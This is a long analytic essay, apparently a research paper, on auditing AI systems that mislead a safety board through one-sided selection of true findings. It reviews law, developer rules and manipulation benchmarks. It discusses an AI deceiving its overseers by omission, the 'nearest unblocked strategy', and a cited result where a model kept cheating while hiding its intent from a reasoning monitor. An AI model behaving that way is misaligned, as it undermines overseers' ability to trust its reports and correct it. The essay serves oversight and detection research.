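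On this approach, whether an untitled docket implies that it is representative depends partly on evidence about its readers. An auditor could ask board members how they think the agenda setter chooses findings, or look for a written description of the agenda setter's job. If the agenda setter acts as the board's own secretariat, members probably expect a fair sample, and the price of a nearly new car gives buyers a similar expectation. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Omnicare* that, under common law, an opinion is especially likely to imply supporting facts when the speaker knows things the listener doesn't. The agenda setter is in that position because it has seen the whole pool of findings and the board hasn't.

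A disclaimer might remove the implication, but only if readers notice it and can use it. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. The board would learn little from a note at the end that read "selected findings". If the first line read "twenty of the forty findings count against release", the board could correct for the slant, and it would return to 50% if it also knew that the findings were equally weighty.

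### Duty, materiality and a decision

The consumer and securities tests depend on the person who presents the facts owing some duty to the reader. Sellers must not mislead buyers, and companies that issue shares must disclose certain things to investors. Without such a duty, or a statement that would mislead if left incomplete, silence generally isn't unlawful. An AI system's operator may owe a safety board nothing beyond what their contract requires, so the law's objection to half-truths doesn't automatically apply there.

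The tests also need a standard of what is material, or every filing would have to include everything. The FTC often presumes that information about health or safety is material. If buyers care about a feature, the FTC doesn't have to show that they are right to care. The same approach would avoid some disputes over which audit findings matter. If the board has said in advance that it cares about failures to stop, an auditor needn't prove that these deserve more weight than data leaks.

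Finally, there must be a decision that the omission could change. In consumer law that decision is a purchase, and here it could be the board's vote on release. A single decision is harder to identify for somebody who scrolls through vaccine stories for three months.

Suppose the board releases a system if it is at least 75% confident that the system is safe. A docket of six favourable and two unfavourable findings leaves it 94% confident. Adding one missing unfavourable finding would lower this to 89%, and adding two would lower it to 80%, so the board would still release the system. Adding three would lower it to 67% and stop the release. An auditor who asks about each missing finding separately would conclude that none is decisive. Applying the net impression test avoids this mistake because the auditor considers the omissions together.

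### One filing or a year of dockets

Courts and regulators mostly apply these tests to one advertisement, sale or filing. Section 11, for example, covers a registration statement as it stood when it took effect. The tests therefore work better for the docket of six and two than for the year of monthly dockets that each lean five to three. A reasonable reader wouldn't expect exact proportions in any one monthly docket, but over the year the board reads 60 favourable findings and 36 unfavourable ones, and no single docket shows an imbalance that large.

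Some doctrines do extend to a series of acts. The FTC considers the "course of dealing" between seller and buyer, and it found a mail-order company, Jay Norris, deceptive for failing to consistently keep its promises of prompt delivery. One late parcel could be an accident, but repeated delays showed that the promise was misleading. The company's deliveries were easy to judge because it had made an express promise. If an agenda setter promised representative dockets, an auditor could similarly check a year of dockets against that promise.

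The FTC also holds that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. So a later docket full of bad news wouldn't necessarily excuse a misleading first one. The EU directive likewise counts a "course of conduct" as a commercial practice, though Article 7 still requires a likely effect on a consumer's transactional decision.

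In securities law, Rule 10b-5(c) prohibits a "course of business" that operates as a fraud. This wording could cover a year of filings taken together, but someone suing under it must prove that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. That would be difficult if an AI system had chosen what to leave out. In a footnote to *Macquarie*, the U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether Rule 10b-5(c) covers pure omissions.

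Repetition usually helps consumers, because a buyer who dislikes an inexpensive product can choose another brand next time. The FTC is therefore more reluctant to bring deception cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge. The board also sees dockets often, since they come monthly, but it can't learn to judge them from experience because it never sees the pools.

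## Current rules and tests for manipulation by AI

Consumer and securities law protects buyers and investors, and a safety board is neither. Newer European Union rules for AI systems and online platforms apply even without a sale. AI developers have published rules for their own models, and researchers have built tests for manipulation in conversations. Several of these rules and tests cover omission or selective emphasis, but hardly any require comparing what an AI system showed with what it could have shown.

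### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which predates most of these rules, organises the possible definitions of manipulation around four concepts. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, and we can judge this without deciding whether it has a mind. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is how much the influence hurts them.

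An AI system that prepares dockets and is rewarded for each approval has an incentive to favour good news. This doesn't show that it acts on the incentive, since it may have had too little training to discover what works. Carroll and colleagues suggest detecting intent by checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. They also warn that a system rewarded over many steps has more opportunities to manipulate. For example, a video recommender might make someone addicted over a hundred videos, which it couldn't do with one.

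Harm is hard to measure because the measurement needs a baseline. If the baseline is people's own earlier state, every change counts as damage, even when a board rightly changes its mind after learning of a real fault. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how people would have changed without the recommender. A safety board would have read something anyway, so a fair docket from the same pool is a more natural comparison.

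"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" concluded in 2023 that there was no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. Later rules differ in which of the paper's four concepts (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) they rely on, and this largely determines how they would treat the docket of six favourable and two unfavourable findings.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

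Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
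4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The docket plausibly changes the board's decision, at least if the board requires 75% confidence for release. The dispute would be about technique and harm.

The board reads each finding consciously, so the technique isn't subliminal. The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also apply the ban to systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it. Under the guidelines, both false and misleading information can be deceptive. A regulator would still have to show that eight accurate findings mislead when presented together. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could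 interpret the article more narrowly.

Whether harm is likely depends on what the new AI system does. If it controls medical equipment, releasing it on evenly split evidence could well put patients at risk of significant harm, but the same docket would probably be lawful if the system recommends restaurants. As Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the Act defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

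The ban applies to the use of a system and its effect on a person or group, so an investigator could examine the year of dockets as one practice instead of only single replies. But to prove that the dockets impaired the board's decision, she would need the pools, which Article 5 doesn't require anyone to keep. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

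### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. One developer's safety framework, hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), uses the same four categories.

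The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs. It mentions large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. A safety board fits the second description well. The Code also specifically mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect.

Even so, the docket would not itself breach the Code, which concerns the risks a model poses across its uses and what the developer does about them. A signatory would fall short if it failed to assess or reduce the risk that its model could steer such a board. The signatory might assess this risk only with persuasive conversations and never test how the model selects material from a file.

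### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, so it covers social media feeds like those that spread true but misleading vaccine stories. It would not normally cover a private briefing for a safety board.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their *recommender systems*, the software that selects and orders what users see. Platforms must list the most significant criteria and explain why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Airline reservation systems have a similar duty to disclose their ranking criteria, though a rival airline could also obtain the exact weights. A user who knows that a feed favours posts with many comments still can't tell which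 posts it left out. A one-sided feed therefore complies with Article 27 if the platform describes its ranking accurately.

Articles 34 and 35 come much closer to a pattern test. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, civic discourse and public health. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing the recommender system.

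The assessment covers a whole service and its effect on its users. A feed that shows millions of users ten accurate reports of rare deaths and nothing about the safety of vaccines could count as a risk to public health, even though no single report is illegal. But the articles don't define a fair selection. The platform makes the first assessment itself, and an independent auditor reviews its compliance. The auditor also needs access to data, because an auditor who receives only popular posts can't tell what the ranking suppressed.

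In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over its misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to the risks from its recommender systems, including a planned switch to ranking by Grok, the AI model made by X's sister company xAI.

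### What developers tell their models

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, says the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Under the spec, an assistant also lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

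Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". It allows Claude to choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as Claude doesn't mislead. It also states that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

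The docket would violate both documents if the assistant had left out unfavourable findings to win approval. Both cover more than false statements, and they could apply to a year of briefings as easily as to one reply. But both passages depend on purpose, and an assistant whose training gave it a habit of putting good news first may not intend to mislead anybody. The Model Spec's rule about agendas also concerns the assistant's own agenda. If the developer of the new AI system instructed the assistant to favour release, the agenda would be the developer's, and the rule against withholding information would matter more.

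Companies can use these documents to train models and to judge their replies, but a written rule doesn't show how often a model follows it. To test for omissions, someone would have to give the model a known set of sources and check what it left out.

### Google DeepMind's capability threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets *Critical Capability Levels*, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It does not tell a model how to behave. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version, released in September 2025. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts.

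A model below this threshold can still send a misleading docket, and one above it may behave well. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and ties it to direct interactions between people and AI. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version still lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also groups manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks, as a "dual-use" capability. Neither heading fits well when an assistant has learned to lean towards approval and nobody is misusing it.

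The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. However, Google DeepMind has published how it measures manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked with the model or read a set of cards. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

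The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative cues, and in another they told it not to invent information or deceive the participant. They then measured separately how often the model used manipulative cues and how much it changed what participants believed and did.

For the first measure, another language model checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. None covers omission or order, so the docket would pass.

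When the researchers asked for cues, 30.3% of replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants' views or actions about policy. Both generally had more effect than the cards. Some cues seemed to backfire, since conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in the model's favour. These results suggest that a count of cues is a poor guide to how much a model influences people, though they don't prove that the two conditions were equally persuasive.

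Measuring changes in belief could detect the effect of a one-sided selection of arguments, but the experiments used one-sided cards as their baseline. In the investment task, for example, the cards gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation with the model adds to a one-sided selection, but not the effect of the selection itself.

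Suppose that 10% of people would change their minds after reading a balanced set of cards and 40% after a one-sided set. If a model only passed on the one-sided material and also changed 40% of minds, its *odds ratio* would be 1 relative to the one-sided cards, meaning no effect. Relative to the balanced cards it would be 6, because the odds of changing one's mind would be 40 to 60 instead of 10 to 90. To measure the effect of the model's selection, the researchers would need a control group that read a fair selection from the same pool of material.

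Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which involve one person at a time, only partly address the manipulation of groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls for more research on a related gap, the role of AI systems that distribute content.

### Labelling strategies in a conversation

Some newer tests judge a whole conversation, so they may detect influence that builds up over several replies. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios of four turns each. GPT-4o played a user seeking advice, for example about a purchase or a career. The model under test received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A second copy of GPT-4o read the reasoning and the replies and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of fifteen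 strategies.

The strategies include fabrication, false claims of authority, flattery, false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. None is defined by omission or order, even though the purchase scenarios are supposed to test whether an assistant steers people through "selective information presentation". The judge also has no list of what the assistant could have told the user.

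"Strategic sandbagging" is the label that best fits the docket. In AI research the term usually means deliberately underperforming on a test, but Yue and colleagues use it for hiding a preferred conclusion behind a neutral manner. If the assistant's written reasoning showed that it wanted the board to approve release, the judge could give the docket a high score under this label. Without that evidence, the judge would have eight accurate findings and little reason to object.

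Scores for strategic sandbagging are hard to interpret. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first, its sandbagging score went up. Across models and types of scenario, higher scores also went with users who resisted influence better. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the judge sometimes scores ordinary neutrality as concealment. After adjustment for each annotator's scoring habits, the judge's total scores correlated at 0.46 with those of human annotators, so the two shared only about 21% of their variation.

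Other researchers have tried showing such labels to users during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden goal for advice. Some of them used an interface that highlighted and explained manipulative wording in each message and tracked the model's tactics. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the hidden goal than those of participants without the interface. The interface concentrates on emotionally manipulative tactics, such as flattery and claims of scarcity, so it would have nothing to highlight in the docket's fairly worded findings.

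### A test for misleading omissions

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that could cover the docket. ASSERT is a procedure for auditing AI systems that requires researchers to write down exactly what they measure and how. In the main case study, the researchers audit models for deception in conversations of up to six turns.

The audit compares what a model conveys with a *reference basis*, which consists of the documents, tool results and other facts that the researchers designate as the truth for that scenario. A *misleading omission* is a selectively incomplete account that creates a material false impression relative to this basis, given what the user asked and how the model framed its answer. For example, an assistant might say that a plan is approved but leave out that approval depends on a safety review. A false impression is material if correcting it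 would plausibly make a real difference to the user's understanding, reliance or decision.

Under Fogliato and colleagues' definition, an incomplete response counts only if it creates a materially misleading overall impression. They also leave out intent, because a transcript can't reliably reveal it. Their approach therefore avoids a difficulty in the developers' rules and resembles the net impression test in consumer law.

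The verdict on the docket depends on the reference basis. If it contains only the eight findings the assistant presented, nothing is missing and the docket passes. If it contains all forty findings, a judge can see that the pool is evenly split. The docket should then fail if the board asked for a summary of the evidence, but not if it asked for the developer's best arguments. The researchers have to put the full pool into the scenario themselves, because the audit can't supply it.

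A series of mild leans is harder to catch because each transcript either passes or fails, and the system's score is the percentage that pass. One docket of five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones is weak evidence of bias, so a cautious judge might pass every docket in the year. A stricter judge might fail them all, but the score still wouldn't show which way they leaned. Twelve dockets that all leaned towards release would get the same score as twelve that alternated between leaning towards and against it, even though the alternating dockets would leave the board at 50%. Researchers could treat the whole year as one transcript, with all twelve pools as its reference basis, but the published case study doesn't try this.

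The case study also shows how much such scores depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 was the model under test, and when it judged its own 120 transcripts, it passed 82% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of the same transcripts, and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5 and Claude had similar pass rates, but they disagreed about 26 transcripts and agreed on only ten failures.

The audit has ten criteria, and a transcript fails if it breaks any that apply, so small judging errors can add up. If a judge wrongly found a breach 2% of the time on each criterion, independently, a perfectly honest system would pass only about 82% of transcripts on which all ten applied, which happens to equal GPT-5.5's score. Fogliato and colleagues warn of this effect but don't estimate how often their judges raise false alarms. An audit of dockets would need examples with known leans to measure its judges' false alarm rate.

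### What an assessor would need

The table lists what each rule or test judges, and what somebody applying it would need in order to assess the omissions.

| Rule or test | What it judges | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The use of an AI system and its effect on a person or group | The pool, and evidence of how the board would have decided with a fair docket |
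| Code of Practice | A model's risks across its uses | Trials in which the model selects from known pools for decision-makers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | A platform's description of its ranking | The posts the ranking passed over |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A whole service and its effects on society | Records of the posts that were eligible for users' feeds and the posts they saw |
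| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | An assistant's conduct | The pool, and evidence of why the assistant left findings out |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Cues in each reply, and changes in groups of participants | A control group that reads a fair selection |
| Yue and colleagues | A conversation of four turns | The sources available to the assistant at each turn |
| Fogliato and colleagues | A transcript | The pool as the reference basis, and a record of which way each transcript leans |

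In most rows, the missing evidence is some version of the pool. The other rows require a comparison with what people would have believed or decided after a fair selection, and constructing that selection also requires the pool.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a company trains an AI system to win the board's approval and forbids it to lie or apply pressure. The system may then adopt what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If a system is optimised for an outcome and a rule forbids some ways of reaching it, the system tends to find the best way that the rule doesn't cover. That way often resembles the forbidden ones, because whatever made them effective still works.

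An invented example shows the reasoning. Imagine that training tries four kinds of docket, with these results:

| Docket | Approval rate | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented favourable test | 90% | Yes |
| Falsely claims that the board must decide today | 85% | Yes |
| Six favourable and two unfavourable findings, all true | 80% | No |
| Four favourable and four unfavourable findings, all true | 50% | No |

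Adding the rule shifts what training favours from the invented test to the lopsided docket. This is some improvement, because the board no longer reads falsehoods, but the reward for approval still pushes the system away from the fair docket. If the fair docket had won approval 85% of the time, the same training would have favoured honesty. The argument therefore depends on both what the board rewards and what the rule omits.

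Routing could plausibly be used for manipulation because the system's job is already to select and order findings. Manipulation through routing needs no false statement, and many existing tests look for things like falsehood, fear and false urgency. Routing also gives the system many small choices whose effects can add up, as we would expect from Carroll and colleagues' point about long-term rewards.

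After the 1984 rules restricted the main display of airline reservation systems, some owners moved their bias to secondary displays or to criteria that looked neutral. But those owners understood the rules and were trying to keep their profits, and a trained model may not respond the same way.

Experiments with AI support the argument's general claim more directly. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). After enough training, the model rarely revealed this intention in its reasoning, but it kept cheating. The penalty mainly made the cheating harder to detect from the reasoning. Because the experiment used coding tasks, it doesn't show that a model would learn to select findings.

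Yue and colleagues report a pattern that is closer to manipulation. In their 13,000 conversations, the judge found no cases of two blunt strategies: flatly denying facts the user had described, and sticking to a conclusion after the user had exposed an error in it. Vagueness and subtle blame of the user were much more common. The researchers suggest that safety training penalises the blunt strategies and leaves the subtler ones in place, but they didn't test this by comparing models before and after such training. It is also possible that the simulated users gave the models few openings for the blunt strategies, or that the judge failed to recognise them.

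Another result in the same study counts against a simple version of the argument. When Yue and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 stronger instructions to push for a particular outcome, its users' resistance hardly changed. Under similar instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on emotional blackmail and dependence, and its users resisted less. Yue and colleagues think better safety training may explain the difference. A model trained to avoid misleading people in general, rather than to avoid a list of forbidden acts, might not switch to another method when one is forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to aim for this with their broad wording about selective emphasis and framing.

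The claim that an AI system preparing material for its overseers would drift towards lopsided dockets is still conjecture. None of these studies trained a system on a board's approvals while forbidding false statements, then compared its dockets with the pool they were drawn from. It is also unclear whether real boards would reward lopsided dockets. Users in Yang's data showed no clear preference for a political lean. A board that had once approved a faulty system might give its highest ratings to briefings that opened with bad news.

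## What a pattern test would require of AI systems

To find out whether an AI system prepares lopsided dockets, someone has to compare the dockets with the pools they were drawn from. Investigators could do this much more fully in some of the earlier cases than in others.

| Case | Who knew the pool? | Could anyone define relevance? | Did anyone intend the lean? | Did the selection recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
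| Airline screens | Regulators, from the airlines' schedules | Mostly, by times and stops | Yes, the systems' owners | With every search |
| Antidepressant trials | The FDA, but not most doctors | Yes, by each trial's planned main measure | Unclear | Across 74 trials |
| Social media feeds | The platforms, and researchers in part | Only roughly | Unclear, and possibly nobody | Daily, for each user |
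| AI assistants | Rarely anyone, since audits list only cited sources | For some questions | Often nobody | With every question |
| The safety board | Only the agenda setter | Experts could disagree | Unknown | Monthly, or only once |

Investigators reached the firmest conclusions about airline screens and antidepressant trials. They could list all the flights and trials that might have been presented, and compare what was presented with airline timetables and drug companies' trial plans that predated the dispute. Proof of intent mattered less, since neither the ban on ranking flights by airline nor the measured inflation of drug effects depended on it.

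A pattern test for AI systems would need five steps:

1. Someone other than the agenda setter records the pool.
2. The board states in advance what makes a finding relevant.
3. An auditor obtains a comparison selection from the same pool.
4. She measures how far the docket leans away from it.
5. A lean of a given size has a consequence that everyone knows beforehand.

### Recording the pool and stating a standard

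For the safety board, the record could be a list of all forty findings with their sources and dates. The testers should add the findings themselves, because an agenda setter that kept the list could leave some off. If they also enter each test before running it, as drug companies must for many trials, an auditor will notice tests that never produced a finding.

An assistant that searches the web doesn't choose from a finite list that an auditor could copy. The best substitute is a log of its queries, the documents they returned and the documents it opened. But a query such as "evidence that the system is safe" may return one-sided results before the assistant chooses anything, so the auditor would also have to run her own queries.

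The standard of relevance has to be set first, because an auditor who chose it afterwards could pass or fail many dockets at will. When Fogliato and colleagues changed only how much evidence a judge needed before marking a conversation as deceptive, the pass rate rose from about 80% to above 90%. The board could sort findings into tiers, for example by treating failures to obey a stop order as decisive and minor formatting errors as background.

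Even a rule fixed in advance can favor one side, as ranking findings by number of trials might. An auditor can apply the rule to the whole pool of findings and show the board the resulting docket. The board can then change the rule or keep it, knowing its effect.

### Three comparison selections

The simplest comparison is a random sample. A computer draws eight of the forty findings, and because it ignores their content, it has no tendency to favour either side. It also ignores importance, so it might draw eight trivial findings. If the board has sorted the findings into tiers, the computer can draw only from the decisive ones.

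A second person or AI system, picking eight findings without seeing the docket, can take each finding's importance into account. But a single comparison with those picks proves little, because even if both selectors drew at random from the evenly split pool, their counts of favourable findings would differ by two or more about 41% of the time.

The more serious problem is that both selectors may be biased in the same direction. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) discuss the related idea of judging an AI system's false statement negligent if almost all similar systems would have been more truthful. They point out that this fails when all the systems in a field have similar incentives. Evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but doing so for many fields would be expensive.

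Suppose the AI system preparing the dockets averages six favourable findings out of eight, and a second selector built on a similar model averages five and a half. If their choices vary as much as random draws, the auditor needs about 120 pairs of dockets, or ten years of monthly meetings, before the gap reaches three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 740 tries. If she instead compares the system's dockets with the random-sample average of four favourable findings, she needs only four dockets.

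There is some evidence that models favour their own transcripts. When Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge transcripts from all three for deception, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each gave its own transcripts the highest pass rate. Grok 4.3 did not, and the judges did not all rank the three models in the same order. Judging honesty is different from choosing findings, but the result is a reason to use a second selector from another developer and to keep the random sample as a check on both selectors.

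The third option is a selection by an opposing party. An opponent of release would pick eight unfavourable findings. These would clearly not be a fair sample, but they would show the board what the docket left out, without anyone having to agree on a standard first. It would also be informative if the opponent could find only three. But two opposed selections of equal length can create a false balance. Eight favourable findings from an advocate and eight unfavourable ones from an opponent leave the board at 50%, whether the pool is split 20 to 20 or 10 to 30.

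None of these selections is neutral, but the test can work without a single correct docket. Fogliato and colleagues suggest trusting a difference between two AI systems only if it is large compared with the shifts that other reasonable ways of measuring would cause. An auditor can apply the same rule to dockets. Six favourable findings would need an explanation if reasonable standards of relevance would put between three and five on the docket, but not if they would put between three and seven there.

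### One docket and ten dockets

Suppose again that all findings are equally important, so that random draws are a fair comparison. In a random draw of eight from a pool of 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable findings, six or more are favourable 11.8% of the time. An auditor who treated one docket with six or more favourable findings as proof of bias would therefore wrongly accuse about 12 in every 100 agenda setters who had drawn at random. If the draws were random, the probability of ten such dockets in a row, from ten independent pools, would be about 5 in 10 billion.

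These figures change completely if the pools hold 28 favourable findings and 12 unfavourable ones:

| Chance under random selection | Pools split 20 to 20 | Pools split 28 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One docket has at least six favourable findings | 11.8% | 55% |
| Ten dockets all have at least six | 5 in 10 billion | 0.2% |
| Ten dockets have at least 60 in total | 5 in 10 million | 17% |

Treating the 0.2% as evidence of bias would implicate even a conscientious agenda setter. In proportion to a pool of 28 favourable findings and 12 others, a docket of eight would hold 5.6 favourable findings, or six after rounding. An agenda setter who kept every docket in proportion would therefore send six favourable findings every time, whereas random draws would sometimes produce four or seven. The total is a better measure, because sixty favourable findings out of eighty is only four more than the average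 of 56 expected from random selection.

The same ten dockets are overwhelming evidence of a lean if the pools were evenly split, but almost no evidence of one if the pools were split 28 to 12. An auditor who has only the dockets can't tell how the pools were split.

The ten-docket figures also hold only if each docket draws on a separate pool. If the agenda setter drew on one pool all year and kept sending the same eight findings, ten dockets would be no better evidence than one.

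### Decisions that never form a series

With evenly split pools, four dockets split six to two are enough to put the total three standard errors above average. If the dockets are split five to three, fifteen dockets are needed. A board that makes one release decision a year would need fifteen years to detect this milder lean, and the developer would have replaced the AI system many times by then.

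Frequent meetings don't solve this if only one of them matters. Suppose an AI system sends eleven dockets with four favourable and four unfavourable findings each, then one with six favourable and two unfavourable for the meeting at which the board votes on release. The year's total is 50 favourable findings out of 96. Random selection would produce at least that many about 37% of the time, so a test of the whole series would miss the one docket that changed the decision.

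For a single decision, the board doesn't need to know whether bias or luck made the docket one-sided. A docket with six findings on one side and two on the other moves the board's estimate from 50% to 94% in either case. If the auditor compares the docket with the pool before the vote, the board can read some of the missing findings or correct its estimate. It needs a series of dockets only to decide whether to keep using the agenda setter.

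An auditor can also create a series artificially, because she can rerun an AI system but not a human official. If she gave it 100 invented pools of findings, each evenly split, an average lean of half a finding would be almost four standard errors from zero. She could also distinguish a filing habit from selection for approval by telling the system in half of the runs that the board hopes to release and in the other half that the board hopes to wait.

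Tarsney proposes similar tests for detecting deceptive tendencies, with thousands of simulated scenarios and a memory reset after each. But a capable system might recognise the test and behave better than it would at a real meeting. He suggests telling such systems as little as possible about the people they deal with and the systems that monitor them.

### Measuring a lean by weight

Counting findings works only if they are about equally important. Suppose eight of the forty findings are decisive and each multiplies or divides the odds by eight, while the other 32 each change them by a factor of two. Six of the decisive findings favour release and two oppose it, while 14 of the minor ones favour it and 18 oppose it. An honest agenda setter who chose by importance would send all eight decisive findings. That docket looks skewed because the full pool is evenly split, but it doesn't mislead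 the board much. It would make the board 99.98% confident in release, compared with 99.6% if the board saw the whole pool.

Counting findings can also miss a real slant. A docket with four favourable findings that each quadruple the odds and four unfavourable ones that each halve them looks balanced, but it leaves the board at 94%, the same as six favourable findings and two unfavourable ones. A developer who trained an AI system to pass a counting test might get dockets like this, which would be another case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

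*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for deception by language models focus far more on fabrication than on omission. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, because it compares a reply with all the material available to the model. One AI agent splits that material into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another scores how the reply treats each fact on four scales: omission, distortion, changing the subject and vagueness. The method averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts.

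Cai and colleagues tested this on 600 expert-labelled replies from scenarios that pressured a model to deceive, with two experts doing the labelling. Given one deceptive reply and one honest one, the method scored the deceptive reply higher about 93.5% of the time, or 91% without the weights. On 47 longer conversations the figure was only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, but the method still beat the alternatives they tried.

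The method could show that the docket omits material, but not that it favors one side. If the agent gave each omitted finding the maximum score for omission and zero on the other scales, the average for that finding would be 0.25. With equal weights, a docket that left out 32 of 40 findings would score 0.2 overall. Both the docket of six and two and the fair docket of four and four would get this score. To tell them apart, the method would also have to record which side each omitted finding supports.

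### Asking readers to decide with the full pool

In the most direct check, one group reads the docket, another reads the whole pool, and the auditor compares their votes. This avoids the dispute over weights because readers decide for themselves how much each item matters. Tarsney describes this kind of check for AI systems in general. Evaluators would compare people's initial beliefs or choices, those they reach after reading the system's output, and those they endorse in semi-ideal conditions.

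He considers it unrealistic at scale, because even one model would take thousands of hours and companies use many customised variants. A single docket is more manageable. Suppose 80% of people who read the docket would vote for release, compared with 50% of those who read everything. The auditor would need about 40 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each finding takes ten minutes to read, the reading would take about 320 hours in total. This might be worthwhile before releasing a system that controls medical equipment, but it would be hard to justify every month.

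The readers must also resemble the board. Forty volunteers might overlook a technical flaw that a specialist would consider decisive.

### Consequences and costs

A lean could have several causes, so the response to it should depend on more than its size. In *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, Scala (2026) recommends judging confidence in the evidence separately from the severity of the possible harm. The paper is about online influence campaigns, in which true documents can mislead through selective disclosure and activity that looks coordinated may have arisen without coordination. The framework is still a proposal, and Scala outlines an exercise for evaluating it but reports no results.

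A single docket split six to two before a vote on medical equipment is weak evidence of bias, but bias there could do severe harm. The board could postpone the vote and read more of the pool without accusing anyone. Ten such dockets about a restaurant recommender, drawn from evenly split pools, are strong evidence of a bias that does little harm, and the developer could correct it in the next update.

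Keeping a log takes little work, but someone has to label each finding as favourable or unfavourable, preferably without knowing whether it reached the docket. At five minutes per finding, a pool of forty takes over three hours. The auditor could record every pool and review one docket in four, chosen at random, but she would then need about sixteen months of monthly meetings, instead of four, to detect dockets that always lean six to two. Logs can also contain confidential material. Urgent warnings shouldn't have to wait for a comparison selection and can be reviewed afterwards.

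### Could a wary reader do without the test?

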